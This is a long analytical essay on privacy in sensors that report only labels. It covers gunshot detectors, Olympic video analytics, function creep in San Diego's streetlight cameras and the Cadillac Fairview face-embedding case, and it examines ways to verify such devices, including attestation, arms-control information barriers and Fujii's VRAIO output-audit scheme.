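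Even an unreliable alert can help if it brings police to a victim sooner. In June 2023, officers reached ShotSpotter alerts in an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for emergency calls about shots fired outdoors. Hecke (2026), in *17-minute search for shooting victim renews questions about mayor's ShotSpotter decision*, describes two shootings in Chicago on the same Sunday, in areas where the city had disconnected ShotSpotter in 2024. People who heard the shots could give only a general location, and one victim appears to have waited 17 minutes for help. Two cases cannot show how much faster the response would have been with sensors, but the police lacked an address, which a label-only sensor can send without sending any audio.

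Cities are still divided over gunshot detection. Detroit's council narrowly renewed its ShotSpotter contract in June 2026 (Kinchen, 2026, *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program*), while Chicago is revising its plan to test gunshot detection again (CBS News, *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*).

### Algorithmic cameras at the 2024 Olympics

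A 2023 French law let police and transport companies use software to analyse surveillance video at large events. The software looked for things such as people in forbidden areas, abandoned bags and dangerous crowding, without identifying anyone. It ran on servers and staff could look at the pictures, but its alerts were much like those a label-only camera would send, so the results give a good idea of what a recipient without pictures would face.

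The RATP's figures for the 20 days of the Olympics are the clearest:

| Alert | Correct | False | Passed to the security control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Too many people | 305 | 41 | 1 |

Three-quarters of the 2,085 alerts were correct, but staff forwarded only 14. The RATP attributes this mainly to the many security teams already in the stations. A correct alert can also be useless, for example when the software reports a maintenance worker for being on the tracks, which are a forbidden area. The RATP's staff could see this on a screen, but someone with only labels would have had to investigate about 100 alerts a day on foot.

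The railway company SNCF had similar trouble with abandoned objects. During the Games, 168 of its 270 abandoned-object alerts were false, often because the software had mistaken station furniture or a puddle for luggage. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 concerned cleaning equipment, which left 21 worth checking. SNCF also reported that over 80 per cent of all its 989 alerts during the Games were correct, but by its own totals the share was at most 78 per cent, because at least 54 intrusion alerts were also false.

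Some errors were more serious than an unnecessary trip to check an alert. The software sometimes classified people sitting still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. An operator who saw the picture would notice the mistake at once, but one who saw only the label "abandoned object" would have no indication that it referred to a person.

The town of Cannes tried a different company's software on 17 cameras during its film festival. The software produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, an average of one every 30 seconds. Officers never handled 11,555 of them, and none of the rest required anyone to go to the scene. The gun detector raised alarms for outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and it missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying.

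Later trials in Cannes went better, after the town chose lower cameras and raised the alert threshold. At the Christmas market, the detector picked up soldiers' weapons as well as toy pistols. Officers responded to one weapon alert at the funfair and found a blunt katana won as a prize. No other alert in the town's trials led to a check on the spot.

These figures give little information about missed events. Finding those would have required people to watch the same video and compare results, which the operators rarely did. The Paris police did not compile statistics during the Olympics. At the Paralympics, they counted 42 false alerts among 401 crowd-density alerts, a much better result than anyone achieved with abandoned bags.

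The Comité d'évaluation judged the system's practical value "limited but real". It found extremely few interventions that would not have happened without the software, though the RATP halved its response time after an alert. The heavy police presence probably made the software look less useful than it would be in an ordinary month. In a 2025 review, the Sénat considered the results too patchy to justify either keeping or dropping the system, and noted that all the users had praised it. According to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a critical account by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, a law passed in 2026 extends the trial to 2030 and allows the software around buildings at particular risk as well as at events.

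### Real-time crime centres

A real-time crime centre is a police control room with software that combines camera feeds, sensor data and records from across a city. Hundreds of US police departments have one, and many now use AI software such as Fusus, made by the police supplier Axon, according to KQED's *Flock Is Catching Flak*. Police say the centres help them find missing children and check a dangerous scene before sending anyone in.

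Software can link an alert to other records using only the alert's time and place. If the alert reads "gunshot, 02:14, Mill Street", nearby cameras show who was in the street, and plate readers list the cars that passed in the minutes before and after. Vehicle registrations supply the owners' names, and police files may add earlier arrests.

At the error rates in the example above, most of the people found this way would have nothing to do with a shooting. If nine cars pass during each alert, the software links about 800 cars a day to gunshots, about 780 of them because of false alerts. A driver with an old firearms conviction would probably attract attention, even though the alert had only a 2 per cent chance of being true.

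Such searches are possible only while the other systems keep their data. La Quadrature du Net reports that the 2026 French law extends how long number-plate records are kept to a year and lets police consult them outside a judicial investigation. Police could then use an alert from January to find a driver's name in December, even if nobody followed it up at the time.

Vendors now sell tools for linking records as separate products. In June 2026, SoundThinking announced SafetySmart Field Agent, an AI tool that it says connects "billions of disparate data points". A city can therefore buy its gunshot alerts and a tool for searching police data from the same company.

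A crime centre can also help people whom an alert has put under suspicion. If a street camera shows teenagers lighting a firework, for example, a dispatcher can call off the patrol. But this depends on another device recording the street, and a microphone that erases its audio protects passers-by less when it is next to a camera that keeps its footage.

A city could let its staff look through nearby cameras after any alert but search plate records only once officers had found evidence of a shooting. In New York in June 2023, that rule would have cut the number of alerts that allowed a plate search from 940 to 122. The police would lose some time looking for a fleeing car, and they could not search plate records after a real shooting that left no evidence.

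## How the restriction to labels is lifted in practice

The restriction that only labels leave a sensor is usually a rule that somebody can change, like a limit on searching license plate records. The camera or microphone still produces raw data, and the device still has memory and a network connection, so whoever controls the software can start keeping or sending more, often without anyone outside noticing.

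### San Diego's streetlights

In 2016, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and other sensors. The city's Sustainability Department proposed the project, and officials told the council that the lights would save energy, measure air quality and count passing cars, bicycles and pedestrians. Nobody mentioned fighting crime, according to Voice of San Diego, a local news outlet. Installation began in 2017, and Wray (2023) puts the number of lights at 3,200.

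San Diego's streetlight sensors were, on paper, close to a label-only system. The city's *Smart Streetlights* (2019), a fact sheet for residents, explains that they sent "anonymous metadata" about traffic, pedestrians and parking to a cloud database, which kept it for seven years. The video stayed on the sensors, which recorded over it every five days. But by 2019, according to the same fact sheet, police could request the video when investigating serious crimes.

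San Diego police discovered the cameras by chance when investigators looking for video of a fatal fight noticed one in a streetlamp at the intersection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego police ramp up use of streetlamp cameras to crack cases* (2019). Bowen's *Under Pressure From Privacy Advocates, San Diego Mayor Shuts Down Streetlight Cameras* reports that police began using the footage in August 2018 and wrote a policy for it about six months later.

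This is function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond those that the public or its representatives approved. The original purpose had failed, which probably made the change easier. Bowen reports that the cameras never produced valuable data for saving energy or planning transport. In September 2020 the mayor, Kevin Faulconer, briefly proposed handing the lights to the police and giving up on transport planning.

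Police use of the cameras grew quickly. City data obtained by NBC 7 San Diego show 175 uses between 11 August 2018 and 28 October 2019, or about 12 a month. Voice of San Diego found that investigators had accessed the cameras at least 392 times by the time the mayor cut off access in September 2020. If the two counts are comparable, the rate rose to about 21 a month after October 2019. The San Diego Police Department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage* (2023) gives a lower total of 322, perhaps because it counts only the times detectives obtained evidence.

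Despite the rule about serious crimes, the investigations included vandalism and illegal dumping. Voice of San Diego reported that in late May and early June 2020, during protests over the treatment of Black Americans, investigators accessed the cameras at least 35 times in five days. That was more than ten times the average rate, and most of the searches concerned vandalism, looting and thrown objects.

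The footage helped solve serious crimes. Detectives called it critical or helpful in 185 of the 322 instances, including the murder of a man working at a homeless shelter. It could also protect people under suspicion. After a woman died in a crash, it showed that her husband, who was driving, was not at fault because the other driver had run a red light. The San Diego City Attorney's *10 Things You Should Know About Smart Streetlights* (2020) says that footage exonerated innocent people. A streetlight also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a fleeing man, and the images later helped convict the deputy.

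A list of cases like these makes it much harder to argue that a city's cameras should erase their video immediately. The best time to make that argument was in 2016, when the council was approving a traffic counter and had no reason to think about murder investigations.

### Turning the cameras off

Even the city had trouble restoring the restriction. In late June 2020, with no funding for the coming year, officials asked the vendor, Ubicquia, to turn everything off. Its chief executive, Ian Aaron, replied on 1 July that the company had deactivated the devices that collected traffic and environmental data, but would leave the cameras on and give the police access at no charge. The mayor accepted this. For the next two months, the police could still get video from lights that the council had approved as traffic sensors.

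Aaron justified the decision partly by claiming the streetlights had helped solve more than 380 violent crimes, but the police log does not support this. Investigators marked the footage "not helpful" in 29 per cent of cases, and in another 16 per cent it did not lead to charges or prosecution, although some investigations were still open.

On 9 September, Faulconer ordered staff to cut off access until the council passed a law on surveillance technology. Staff couldn't switch off the cameras without also turning off hundreds of street lamps, because they shared a power supply. Instead, AT&T disconnected the devices from the network and Ubicquia removed the city's login credentials. The cameras kept recording, and each still held the last five days of video.

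Five days later, a city manager asked Ubicquia to reduce the storage period to zero. Aaron said he would be happy to help once the city had paid for the previous year. The proposed contract included $771,480 for that year. In November, Voice of San Diego reported that the company still had not made the change. A city spokeswoman said that the video was encrypted and only Ubicquia could decrypt it. This protected the video from thieves but left the city dependent on a company it was in dispute with.

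*How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"* (In These Times) reports that police and prosecutors with warrants continued to download video from the devices by hand after the cameras were disconnected. This stopped only when the devices broke down from lack of maintenance.

In March 2023, the police proposed bringing back some of the streetlights and adding automatic number-plate readers. The city had reassured residents in its 2019 fact sheet that the system had no plate readers. The new network had 500 Ubicquia cameras with plate-reading technology from Flock Safety.

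The council ended this second version on 16 November 2026. It voted 7–0 to suspend the plate readers and 5–2 to reject the policy for using the streetlight cameras, according to *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (Balc, 2026). The contract, worth nearly $12 million, did not allow the city to keep one system without the other. By noon the next day, every police officer except two administrators had lost access. Flock confirmed on 20 November that it had disconnected its services, and Ubicquia is due to remove the cameras at no charge. These details come from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (PANA, 2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by a group that campaigned against the cameras. The city is working with Flock to delete the data, except what police have already saved as evidence.

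### Five million faces on an old server

San Diego at least knew that the sensors stored video. Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest owners of shopping malls, told investigators that its system kept only anonymous information, but its supplier had been keeping much more.

In the summer of 2018, the company used small cameras behind the glass of its touch-screen directories in 12 Canadian malls to estimate the age and sex of people looking at the screens. It called this "Anonymous Video Analytics". The public learned of it that July, when someone posted a photograph on Reddit of a Calgary directory displaying program code with the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer".

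The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), conducted with the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia, reconstructed what the software did. When it detected a face, it held the image in memory. A face-recognition program called FaceNet turned the image into an embedding, and the software estimated the probability that the person was male or female and belonged to each of eight age groups. It then overwrote the image. The investigators confirmed Cadillac Fairview's statement that images existed only for milliseconds.

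But the company had also said that it retained only the estimates of age and sex. When the investigators examined data from a directory, they found that the directory also sent the embedding to servers run by Mappedin, which supplied the directories. It sent each embedding with a number for the face, the identity of the camera, the name of the mall and the time. Mappedin's database, on a server the company no longer used, contained 5,061,324 embeddings from an unknown number of people.

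Nobody could explain why, and Mappedin said that the person who had written the code no longer worked there. The investigators found no evidence that either company had used the embeddings to identify anyone. Cadillac Fairview stopped using the system in July 2018 and later deleted the embeddings it did not have to keep for legal reasons.

The embeddings could still have caused harm if somebody had stolen them and compared them with embeddings of known people. At a common size of 2,048 bytes each, all five million would take up about 10 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

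An engineering professor hired by Cadillac Fairview had missed the problem, concluding that the software "does not report any personal information of the customers". He based this on parts of the program's code and some correspondence about the investigation, whereas the investigators examined the data that had arrived at Mappedin. They also found 16 hours of video from tests at two malls, some of it with sound.

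The case probably involved carelessness more than a plan to track shoppers, and the company's managers may have believed their own description of the product. In one way this is more worrying, because a company with no interest in identifying anyone still accumulated millions of records that could be used to identify people.

### Sound that gunshot sensors keep

It was also unclear how long ShotSpotter's sensors kept their audio. When the ACLU asked the company's chief executive, he said "hours or days not weeks", and the ACLU's writer got the impression that it was 48 hours. In 2019, the New York University auditors found that it was 72 hours. The company may have changed the period in between, but someone who relied on the ACLU's account would have underestimated it by a day.

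The Policing Project's *Privacy Audit & Assessment of ShotSpotter, Inc.'s Gunshot Detection Technology* (2020) led the company to cut the time its sensors stored audio to 30 hours. The auditors chose 30 hours because the company told them that police reported most missed gunshots within that time. They considered recommending that the sensors store no audio, and acknowledged that this would substantially limit the chance of voice surveillance. They decided against it because staff were searching the recordings for three or four missed or wrongly located gunshots a day.

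That is a small number for a company that then served nearly 100 jurisdictions. The ACLU account gives 15 to 20 sensors per square mile, so even with the shorter period, the sensors in each square mile hold 450 to 600 hours of recorded sound at any moment. The searches may be worthwhile if they help police find a victim or solve a shooting, but the auditors did not measure how often they did, or assess how accurately the system detected gunshots.

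The audit describes real limits on access. Staff can search for a missed shot only if they have evidence such as shell casings or an eyewitness, and they examine pictures of the sound waves before listening to any audio. After the audit, the company removed access for some employees, including executives. It also shortened the clips it sent after such searches, which had included up to two seconds before the shot and four seconds after it.

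However, most of these limits depend on how the company chooses to run its business. Before 2012, police departments controlled the review and downloading of audio. The company took over this work when it changed its technology and business model, and it could presumably change them again. It keeps its clips indefinitely.

Prosecutors have already used voices recorded by the sensors in court. The audit mentions a handful of such occasions, and quotes the company as acknowledging three "edge cases" among three million detected incidents, in which sensors recorded people shouting in the street. This suggests that such recordings are very rare, though the figure includes only the cases the company knew about.

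The company paid for the auditors' time and travel and had given their group, the Policing Project, unrestricted funding since 2018. The company's chief executive also sat on the group's advisory board. The Policing Project disclosed these ties and kept control of what it wrote. The ties are a reason for caution about its judgement that the risk is "extremely low", but less so about its finding that the sensors stored three days of audio, because that finding was unflattering to the company.

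### New labels by software update

The company shortened its recordings with a software update. The auditors sent their recommendations in May 2019, and the company expected to have updated every sensor in the United States by early August. The update was good for privacy, but it also shows how quickly a vendor can change what thousands of installed devices do.

The cameras in Cadillac Fairview's directories did nothing when first installed, because they had no software to run them. Mappedin added the face-analysis program later. An inspector on the first day could have correctly reported that the directories analysed nobody.

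In 2025, Flock Safety extended its gunshot detection to human voices in distress. This is a much bigger change than adding another type of loud noise, because the detector has to analyse voices to decide which ones matter. A gunshot detector can ignore voices, and its clips include speech only by accident. When a distress detector is working properly, any clip it sends for someone to check will contain a person's voice.

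The classifier would also have to distinguish screams of distress from excited or playful ones. If each of 1,000 microphones picked up ten excited or playful screams a day and the classifier mistook one in twenty for distress, the police would receive 500 false alerts a day. Detecting screams could also help people who are being attacked, since they may be unable to phone for help. But a city that approved microphones to detect gunshots has considered neither the false alerts nor this benefit, and its residents have no way of knowing that the microphones now detect screams.

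Other devices have a broad list of labels from the start. Motorola Solutions (2023) announced that it had bought the maker of the Halo, a sensor that detects vaping, gunshots, abnormal noise and emergency keywords. A school that buys it to stop pupils vaping therefore also gets a microphone that can recognise at least a few spoken words.

Schools may find even the basic function of these sensors hard to use. Whitney, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unproven Vape Detection Tech Expands Surveillance in Schools, Threatening Privacy*, obtained data from a trial of Halo sensors at four Minneapolis schools. The sensors produced over 20,000 alerts in the 2024–25 school year, including more than 600 at one high school in a single day. The data don't show how many were false, but staff could not have investigated more than one alert a minute. Whitney and colleagues add that schools can compare alerts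 with corridor video and electronic hall passes to identify who was in the room, so each new label gives staff another reason to search those records.

A city or school can limit function creep by approving each label separately and requiring a new vote before the vendor adds one. San Diego's council was able to reject the streetlight policy in 2026 because the police needed its approval, which they had not needed in 2018. This kind of rule works only if the vendor reports its updates honestly or someone can check what the device is running.

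### Microphones that outsiders can take over

Attackers can lift the restriction without anyone's approval. In 2025, researchers showed that outsiders could turn the Halo 3C, a vape detector used in schools and public housing, into a listening device, according to 404 Media's *It Looks Like a School Vape Detector*.

Schools put vape detectors in toilets and changing rooms, where a camera would be unacceptable. Pupils there may be talking about their health or families, and have little choice about using these rooms. Strict rules about what staff do with alerts don't protect pupils from someone who bypasses the alerts and listens to the sound.

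### If there were nothing to open

Vendors of stricter label-only devices can reply that these failures support the case for their products. Most of the harm came from raw data, or embeddings almost as revealing, that a device had stored or could send. Mascareñas (2021), in *Investing in "Privacy-at-the-Sensor" Civic Technologies*, supports this view on engineering grounds, since people can copy, transmit and alter anything a sensor has recorded digitally. He therefore wants public money for sensors that remove sensitive information before recording anything, or that can report only whether a certain kind of object is present. He cites San Diego's cameras, which the city could not turn off without cutting power to the streetlights, as a striking example of poor design.

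The reply is convincing for three of the four kinds of failure. If San Diego's streetlights could have sent only counts, detectives would have had no video to request, and the dispute over the unpaid bill would not have affected anyone's privacy. A sealed sensor that could output only an age group and a sex would have kept Mappedin from collecting embeddings, whatever its former programmer had written. An intruder who took over a school's vape detector would hear nothing if no connection carried sound out of the microphone's module.

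Cities would have to accept losing useful footage, however. San Diego's police would not have had the footage that detectives found useful 185 times, including footage that cleared people of blame, and residents would not have had the recording of the deputy. A council might reasonably decide that some streets need cameras that record, but it could then debate and approve them as police cameras.

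Even if a microphone cannot store or transmit sound, an update to its classifier can add new labels, such as one for screams. The maker can prevent this only by giving up the ability to change the classifier after installation.

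## How outsiders could check that only labels leave

A person standing under a lamp post cannot tell whether its microphone erases the sound it picks up or keeps 30 hours of it, because nothing on the outside shows what the processor is doing. An auditor who intercepts the device's messages may not learn much more, because the encryption that protects them from other outsiders also prevents the auditor from reading them.

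### Policies and datasheets

The easiest check is to read what the operator has published. Helsinki keeps a public register of the city's algorithmic systems, and Barcelona has outside experts evaluate high-stakes algorithms before the city uses them, according to an opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Residents can use a register to learn that a system exists and to hold the city to what it has stated. But a published statement can be false, as Cadillac Fairview's description of its own directories was.

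Some statements are too vague to check. Before Apple released its Vision Pro headset, it said that the system processed camera data so that "individual apps do not need to see your surroundings". *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023) reports that the exact meaning of this promise was unclear, because Apple had not explained whether an app that needed the raw data could get it.

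A datasheet is more specific. Engineers already use datasheets to look up a component's power consumption or operating temperature. In *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors*, Stewart, Warden and colleagues (2023) proposed a version for sensors with built-in classifiers. It would also cover the classifier, its training data, privacy and security features, and the whole device's performance in realistic conditions. They wrote one for their own open-source person detector and another for a commercial detector made by Useful Sensors, where some of them work.

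The datasheet's most useful entry for privacy is probably the list of connections. An inspector can test a claim such as "no Wi-Fi" by opening the case. But the maker writes the datasheet and may leave out trade secrets. Stewart and colleagues also point out that updates after installation make a device hard to document. A datasheet therefore suits a sealed module much better than a networked camera whose software changes every month.

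### Reading the code

A reviewer with the source code, the human-readable form of a program, can follow the sound from the microphone to the buffer and look for any instruction that stores or sends it. This is realistic for a small sound detector but much harder for a camera like the one in Graz, which runs on a general-purpose computer with millions of lines of other people's code. The neural network is harder still to review because it consists of numbers. A reviewer can read its list of labels but cannot easily tell what causes it to output a given label.

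A partial review can miss a leak, as Cadillac Fairview's did. Even a complete review shows only what the reviewed code would do, and the vendor could install something else. To check whether the vendor's program came from the reviewed code, a reviewer can build a program from that code and compare its hash with the vendor's. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the number. If the hashes match, the vendor's program came from the reviewed code, but the sensor on Mill Street may still be running a different program.

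### Watching the traffic

An auditor can also record everything a sensor transmits. Even if encryption hides the content, the total size of the messages limits how much they can contain. If the breaking-glass detector sends one 115-byte message every minute, it sends 165,600 bytes a day. Speech compressed for telephone calls takes about 1,000 bytes a second, so the messages could carry less than three minutes of speech a day.

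Text is far smaller, at 200 bytes for 15 seconds of conversation. A dishonest vendor could fill the same messages with transcripts of almost three and a half hours of talk a day, and the traffic would look identical. Most of that capacity comes from the padding that hides real alerts from burglars. Without the padding, ten alerts a day would leave room for about a minute and a half of talk.

An auditor with the decryption keys could read what the sensor sends. A designer could also put the encryption in a separate box, so that the sensor passes readable labels along a wire that an auditor can tap. Readable labels can still hide a message. If the sensor reported a confidence score with two decimal places every minute, a program could encode about 240 words a day in those digits. Leaving out the score would prevent this.

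Traffic inspection also misses data that leaves by other routes or when nobody is recording the traffic. In San Diego, police collected video by hand from cameras that were no longer connected. A device could store sound and send it later, or send only labels during tests, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected an emissions test.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a device prove cryptographically which software it is running. It is one way to provide what the structured transparency framework calls output verification. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key into a protected chip. Whenever the sensor starts, the chip records the hash of each program before it runs. An auditor sends the sensor a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the hashes with the key. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those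 of the approved software. Because the number is different each time, the sensor cannot pass the check by repeating an old answer.

A city could restart and check every sensor remotely each night. As long as the chip also records the hash of the neural network's file, that hash would no longer match if the vendor had added a scream detector the day before.

A match doesn't show that the approved software is harmless, so somebody still has to review the code. An attacker may be able to take over a program after it starts without changing the recorded hashes. The chip also can't detect a second microphone with its own transmitter in the same case. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker to keep the key secret and the chip to protect it. In 2018, researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors, and anyone with such a key could forge the proof.

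### Hardware that cannot send a recording

Physical limits are stronger evidence because they apply to any software, including malicious software. Limiting a person detector's single output pin to one change a second prevents it from sending sound or video, but the pin could still send about 10,800 bytes a day. That would be enough for 13 minutes of transcribed speech if the maker had hidden a speech recogniser inside. Limiting the pin to one change a minute would reduce this to about 13 seconds of speech a day.

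An auditor then has to confirm that the module matches its drawings and contains no radio or extra wire. This usually means taking it apart, which may leave it unusable, so auditors can open only a sample of the modules.

Auditors also cannot tell from the hardware what the label means. A pin that is supposed to report any person might report only people in headscarves, and auditors would have to test the sensor with many different people to find out.

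### The warhead and the green light

Nuclear arms control has the most developed methods for checking a device that must keep a secret. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle its warheads, and foreign inspectors want to confirm that a closed container holds a real one. A radiation detector could help, but its detailed readings might reveal the weapon's design. The country that owns the warhead, called the host, will not share the design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members from helping other states build such weapons.

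An information barrier is a device that takes the secret measurement and shows the inspectors only an agreed yes-or-no result, typically a green or red light. The host has to trust that the device does not store or leak the readings, and the inspectors have to trust that the host has not rigged it to show green whatever it measures. The inspectors would like to open the device afterward to check it, but the host can't allow this because its memory might still contain the readings.

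Britain and Norway began developing such a device together in 2007. Its detector uses a cooled germanium crystal to measure the energy of gamma rays. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 emit gamma rays at different energies, so the readings show the ratio of one to the other. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240. The electronics check whether plutonium is present and whether the ratio is within the agreed limit, then switch on the green or red light. The two countries kept the design simple so that both could examine every part.

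Britain and Norway tried out an early version of the device in Norway in 2009, during a rehearsal of a full inspection. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain sending the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so the exercise tested the procedures better than it tested the device's ability to recognise a warhead.

Even an accurate green light shows only that the container holds plutonium of the right grade, which could be a lump of metal instead of a warhead. Ordinary computer chips are also a problem, because they have far too many parts for either side to check, and one could be a hidden switch.

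Random selection reduces the risk of tampering. Suppose the countries build ten identical devices, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to open. If the host has rigged one of the ten, there is a 90 per cent chance that the inspectors take it home. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors are certain to take at least one. In either case, they still have to recognise the tampering.

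A city could do the same with its sensors, although random checks would detect mass surveillance far more reliably than a single targeted device. If the vendor had altered 50 of the 500 sensors a city bought, opening 25 at random would give the city a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one altered sensor. If the vendor had altered only the one outside a particular mosque or union office, the chance would be 5 per cent.

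Checking a street sensor is easier than checking arms-control equipment in one respect. An inspector can take the sensor down after months of use and search its memory, because if it really erases its sound, there are no recordings for the search to expose. But the host in arms control is protecting its own secrets and has engineers to help, while the passers-by whose secrets a street sensor could reveal have no part in its design. A privacy regulator would represent them better than the city, which operates the sensors and may want more data.

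### Sensors the public could verify

Mascareñas cites arms control as evidence that verifiable privacy at the sensor is possible. In a 2021 proposal, he asks the US government to fund this kind of technology for cities, mainly through the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. He argues that people have to use public spaces, can't opt out of the sensors there, and are unlikely to trust privacy software because they can't verify it.

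The proposed budget totals $705 million, including $100 million to develop the sensors. The largest item is $200 million in grants, mainly to help local governments buy privacy-preserving technology. Another $150 million would pay for test sites where, among other things, security experts would try to break into the devices.

A further $50 million would go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology for work that includes a scale of privacy levels for sensors. A sensor with a high privacy level could detect a person, but the probability of it identifying them could not exceed a set limit. A sensor with a moderate level could record features such as hair colour, and one with a low level could identify people. Signs would list the technologies in use and warn passers-by where the loss of privacy exceeded a set limit.

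Mascareñas notes that the level may also have to reflect what computers can do with a sensor's output. This seems essential, since a skeleton may look anonymous until someone trains a network to recognise people by how they move. A level assigned one year could be wrong the next, even if the sensor hasn't changed.

Mascareñas gives the example of detecting falls in an older person's home. A camera could have a "smart lens" that blurs faces optically before the light reaches the image sensor, so no sharp picture of a face would exist in digital form. But something has to find the face before the lens can blur it, and that component would need checking too. A lens that is always out of focus avoids this problem, and anyone could check the blur by looking through the lens. Alternatively, strain sensors could detect the slight bending of the building when someone falls. He expects these to be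 more private but less sensitive.

One experiment he cites applies the same idea to warhead inspection. In 2016, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues compared metal cubes, used in place of warheads, by passing neutrons through them without recording the pattern, which would be secret for a real warhead. They set each detector's starting count so that adding the count expected from a trusted reference object would give every detector the same total. If the tested cube matched the reference, all the detectors ended with about the same total, which revealed nothing about the cube's shape. The method would be hard to adapt to street microphones because two gunshots never sound exactly alike.

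### Recording and auditing every output

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, proposes checking what leaves an AI system instead of how it works inside. His scheme, the Verifiable Record of AI Output (VRAIO), is designed for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. Zorz's *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (2026) describes how it would work. The city's AI sits behind a firewall managed by an independent body called the Recorder. Before any output leaves, the operator declares its purpose and the cameras and period it covers. The Recorder, which cannot read the output itself, checks this declaration against legal rules and writes its decision in a tamper-resistant ledger.

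An operator can still lie, for example by claiming to need footage to find a missing child and then using it for something else. Fujii's *No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* (2026) therefore adds surprise audits, in which auditors compare the declaration with what the operator released. In its design, the ledger also stores a hash of each output, so the operator can't show the auditors a different file.

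VRAIO would help detect transcripts that traffic inspection misses. The operator would declare each message to be a gunshot label, and auditors would open a few at random to check whether they contained anything else.

Fujii told Zorz that the expected cost of getting caught should exceed the expected benefit of misuse. If p is the chance that auditors catch a false declaration, F is the penalty and G is the operator's gain, this means

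p × F > G.

Suppose a false declaration is worth $20,000 to an operator, and auditors open one output in 200 and recognise every lie they see. The penalty must then exceed $4 million to make lying unprofitable on average. If the auditors recognise only half the lies they see, it must exceed $8 million. If they open one output in 20 and recognise every lie, it need only exceed $400,000, but they see ten times as much private information.

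If the operator lied 100 times in a year and the auditors opened one output in 200, they would have a 39 per cent chance of catching at least one lie. A single fine for the whole year would have to exceed about $5.1 million to outweigh the $2 million gain. Fines may have little effect on a police force, which would pay them with public money. The scheme also includes criminal liability, which would probably do more to deter individual officers.

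Fujii's 2026 paper adds a sealed program that resembles an information barrier. It reads the output and the facts that are supposed to justify it, but reveals only a score and a verdict. The score is the probability that the purpose follows the rules multiplied by the probability that the content does, given that purpose. In a search for a missing child, a court authorisation might give the purpose a score of 0.95. If the output contained only the child's location, the content might score 0.9, for a total of about 0.86. Adding the movements of everyone nearby might lower the content score to 0.2 and the total to 0.19. (The numbers are invented.)

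The program always gives the same result for the same input, so auditors can run it again to expose a false score. They have to check the court's records to expose a false claim, such as an invented court authorisation. Fujii acknowledges that such claims are difficult to expose when no outside record exists.

He has also applied the scheme to on-device classification in *Smartphone-Based Sensing Network for Emergency Detection* (2026), which describes an app on every phone that would listen constantly, report apparent emergencies such as serious crimes, and delete everything else. Installation would be compulsory, and people could stop the app only by switching off the phone. A separate body, the Gatekeeper, would check the firewall and updates to the phone's operating system, and could demand source code where necessary. VRAIO still depends on people inspecting the software, because a record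 of declared outputs can't reveal an update that secretly sends sound another way.

The scheme is untested. In *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Fujii wrote that work on a prototype had not begun and that VRAIO alone cannot stop hacking. If someone bypasses the firewall, the ledger does not record it.

The operators could also gain influence over the Recorder. Fujii suggests giving the job to a court or to a body between the courts and the government, with several parties overseeing it. He would also assign auditors in rotation and pay large rewards to whistleblowers. These measures would make the system harder to corrupt secretly, but a government that appointed both the Recorder and the auditors could still weaken these protections.

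VRAIO also doesn't protect people from unjust rules. If the law allowed cameras to report Uyghurs to the police, the Recorder would approve every alert, and the audits would confirm that each one contained exactly what the police had declared.

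## Whether being classified by a machine is itself an intrusion

Suppose every possible check confirms that a street microphone classifies each second of sound, erases it and reports only breaking glass, so nobody ever hears what people say near it. Some would say that the people walking past have lost nothing. Others object to software judging everything they do, regardless of who learns the result.

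### The case that only people can invade privacy

Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, defended the first view in December 2005, soon after Americans learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been intercepting communications without court orders. He wrote in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy" (Posner, 2005). The NSA's computers searched for names, addresses and phone numbers that might interest intelligence officers. He argued that a computer is not sentient and that this first sifting kept officers from reading most of the private data.

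The argument applies better to the Mill Street microphone than it did to the NSA, which could keep its data for an officer to read later. Posner also wanted officers to see much of what the computers found. He thought innocent people, such as a terrorist's neighbours, might have useful information, and that the government was entitled to it for national security. The only objection to human inspection he considered valid was that officials might use the data to blackmail or intimidate political enemies, and he thought this was unlikely because the American government could no longer keep secrets.

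Tokson's *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* uses nearly the same premise to protect people from the government. Internet users expose their emails and searches to companies' computers, and US courts had begun to treat this like telling another person, which can make users lose their constitutional protection. Tokson argues that people whose information reaches only automated systems suffer "no cognizable loss of privacy", so they still have privacy for the law to protect. Someone can therefore agree with Posner that processing by a computer does not itself invade privacy and still want to keep officers from seeing the results.

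Human observers can also be more intrusive than software. In *Unblinking Eyes*, Macnish (2012) imagines John, a camera operator, who sees his former girlfriend Jessica go into a shop selling lingerie and sex toys. If he were standing in the street, she could notice him and come back another day. Software that looks for abandoned bags would not single her out for who she is.

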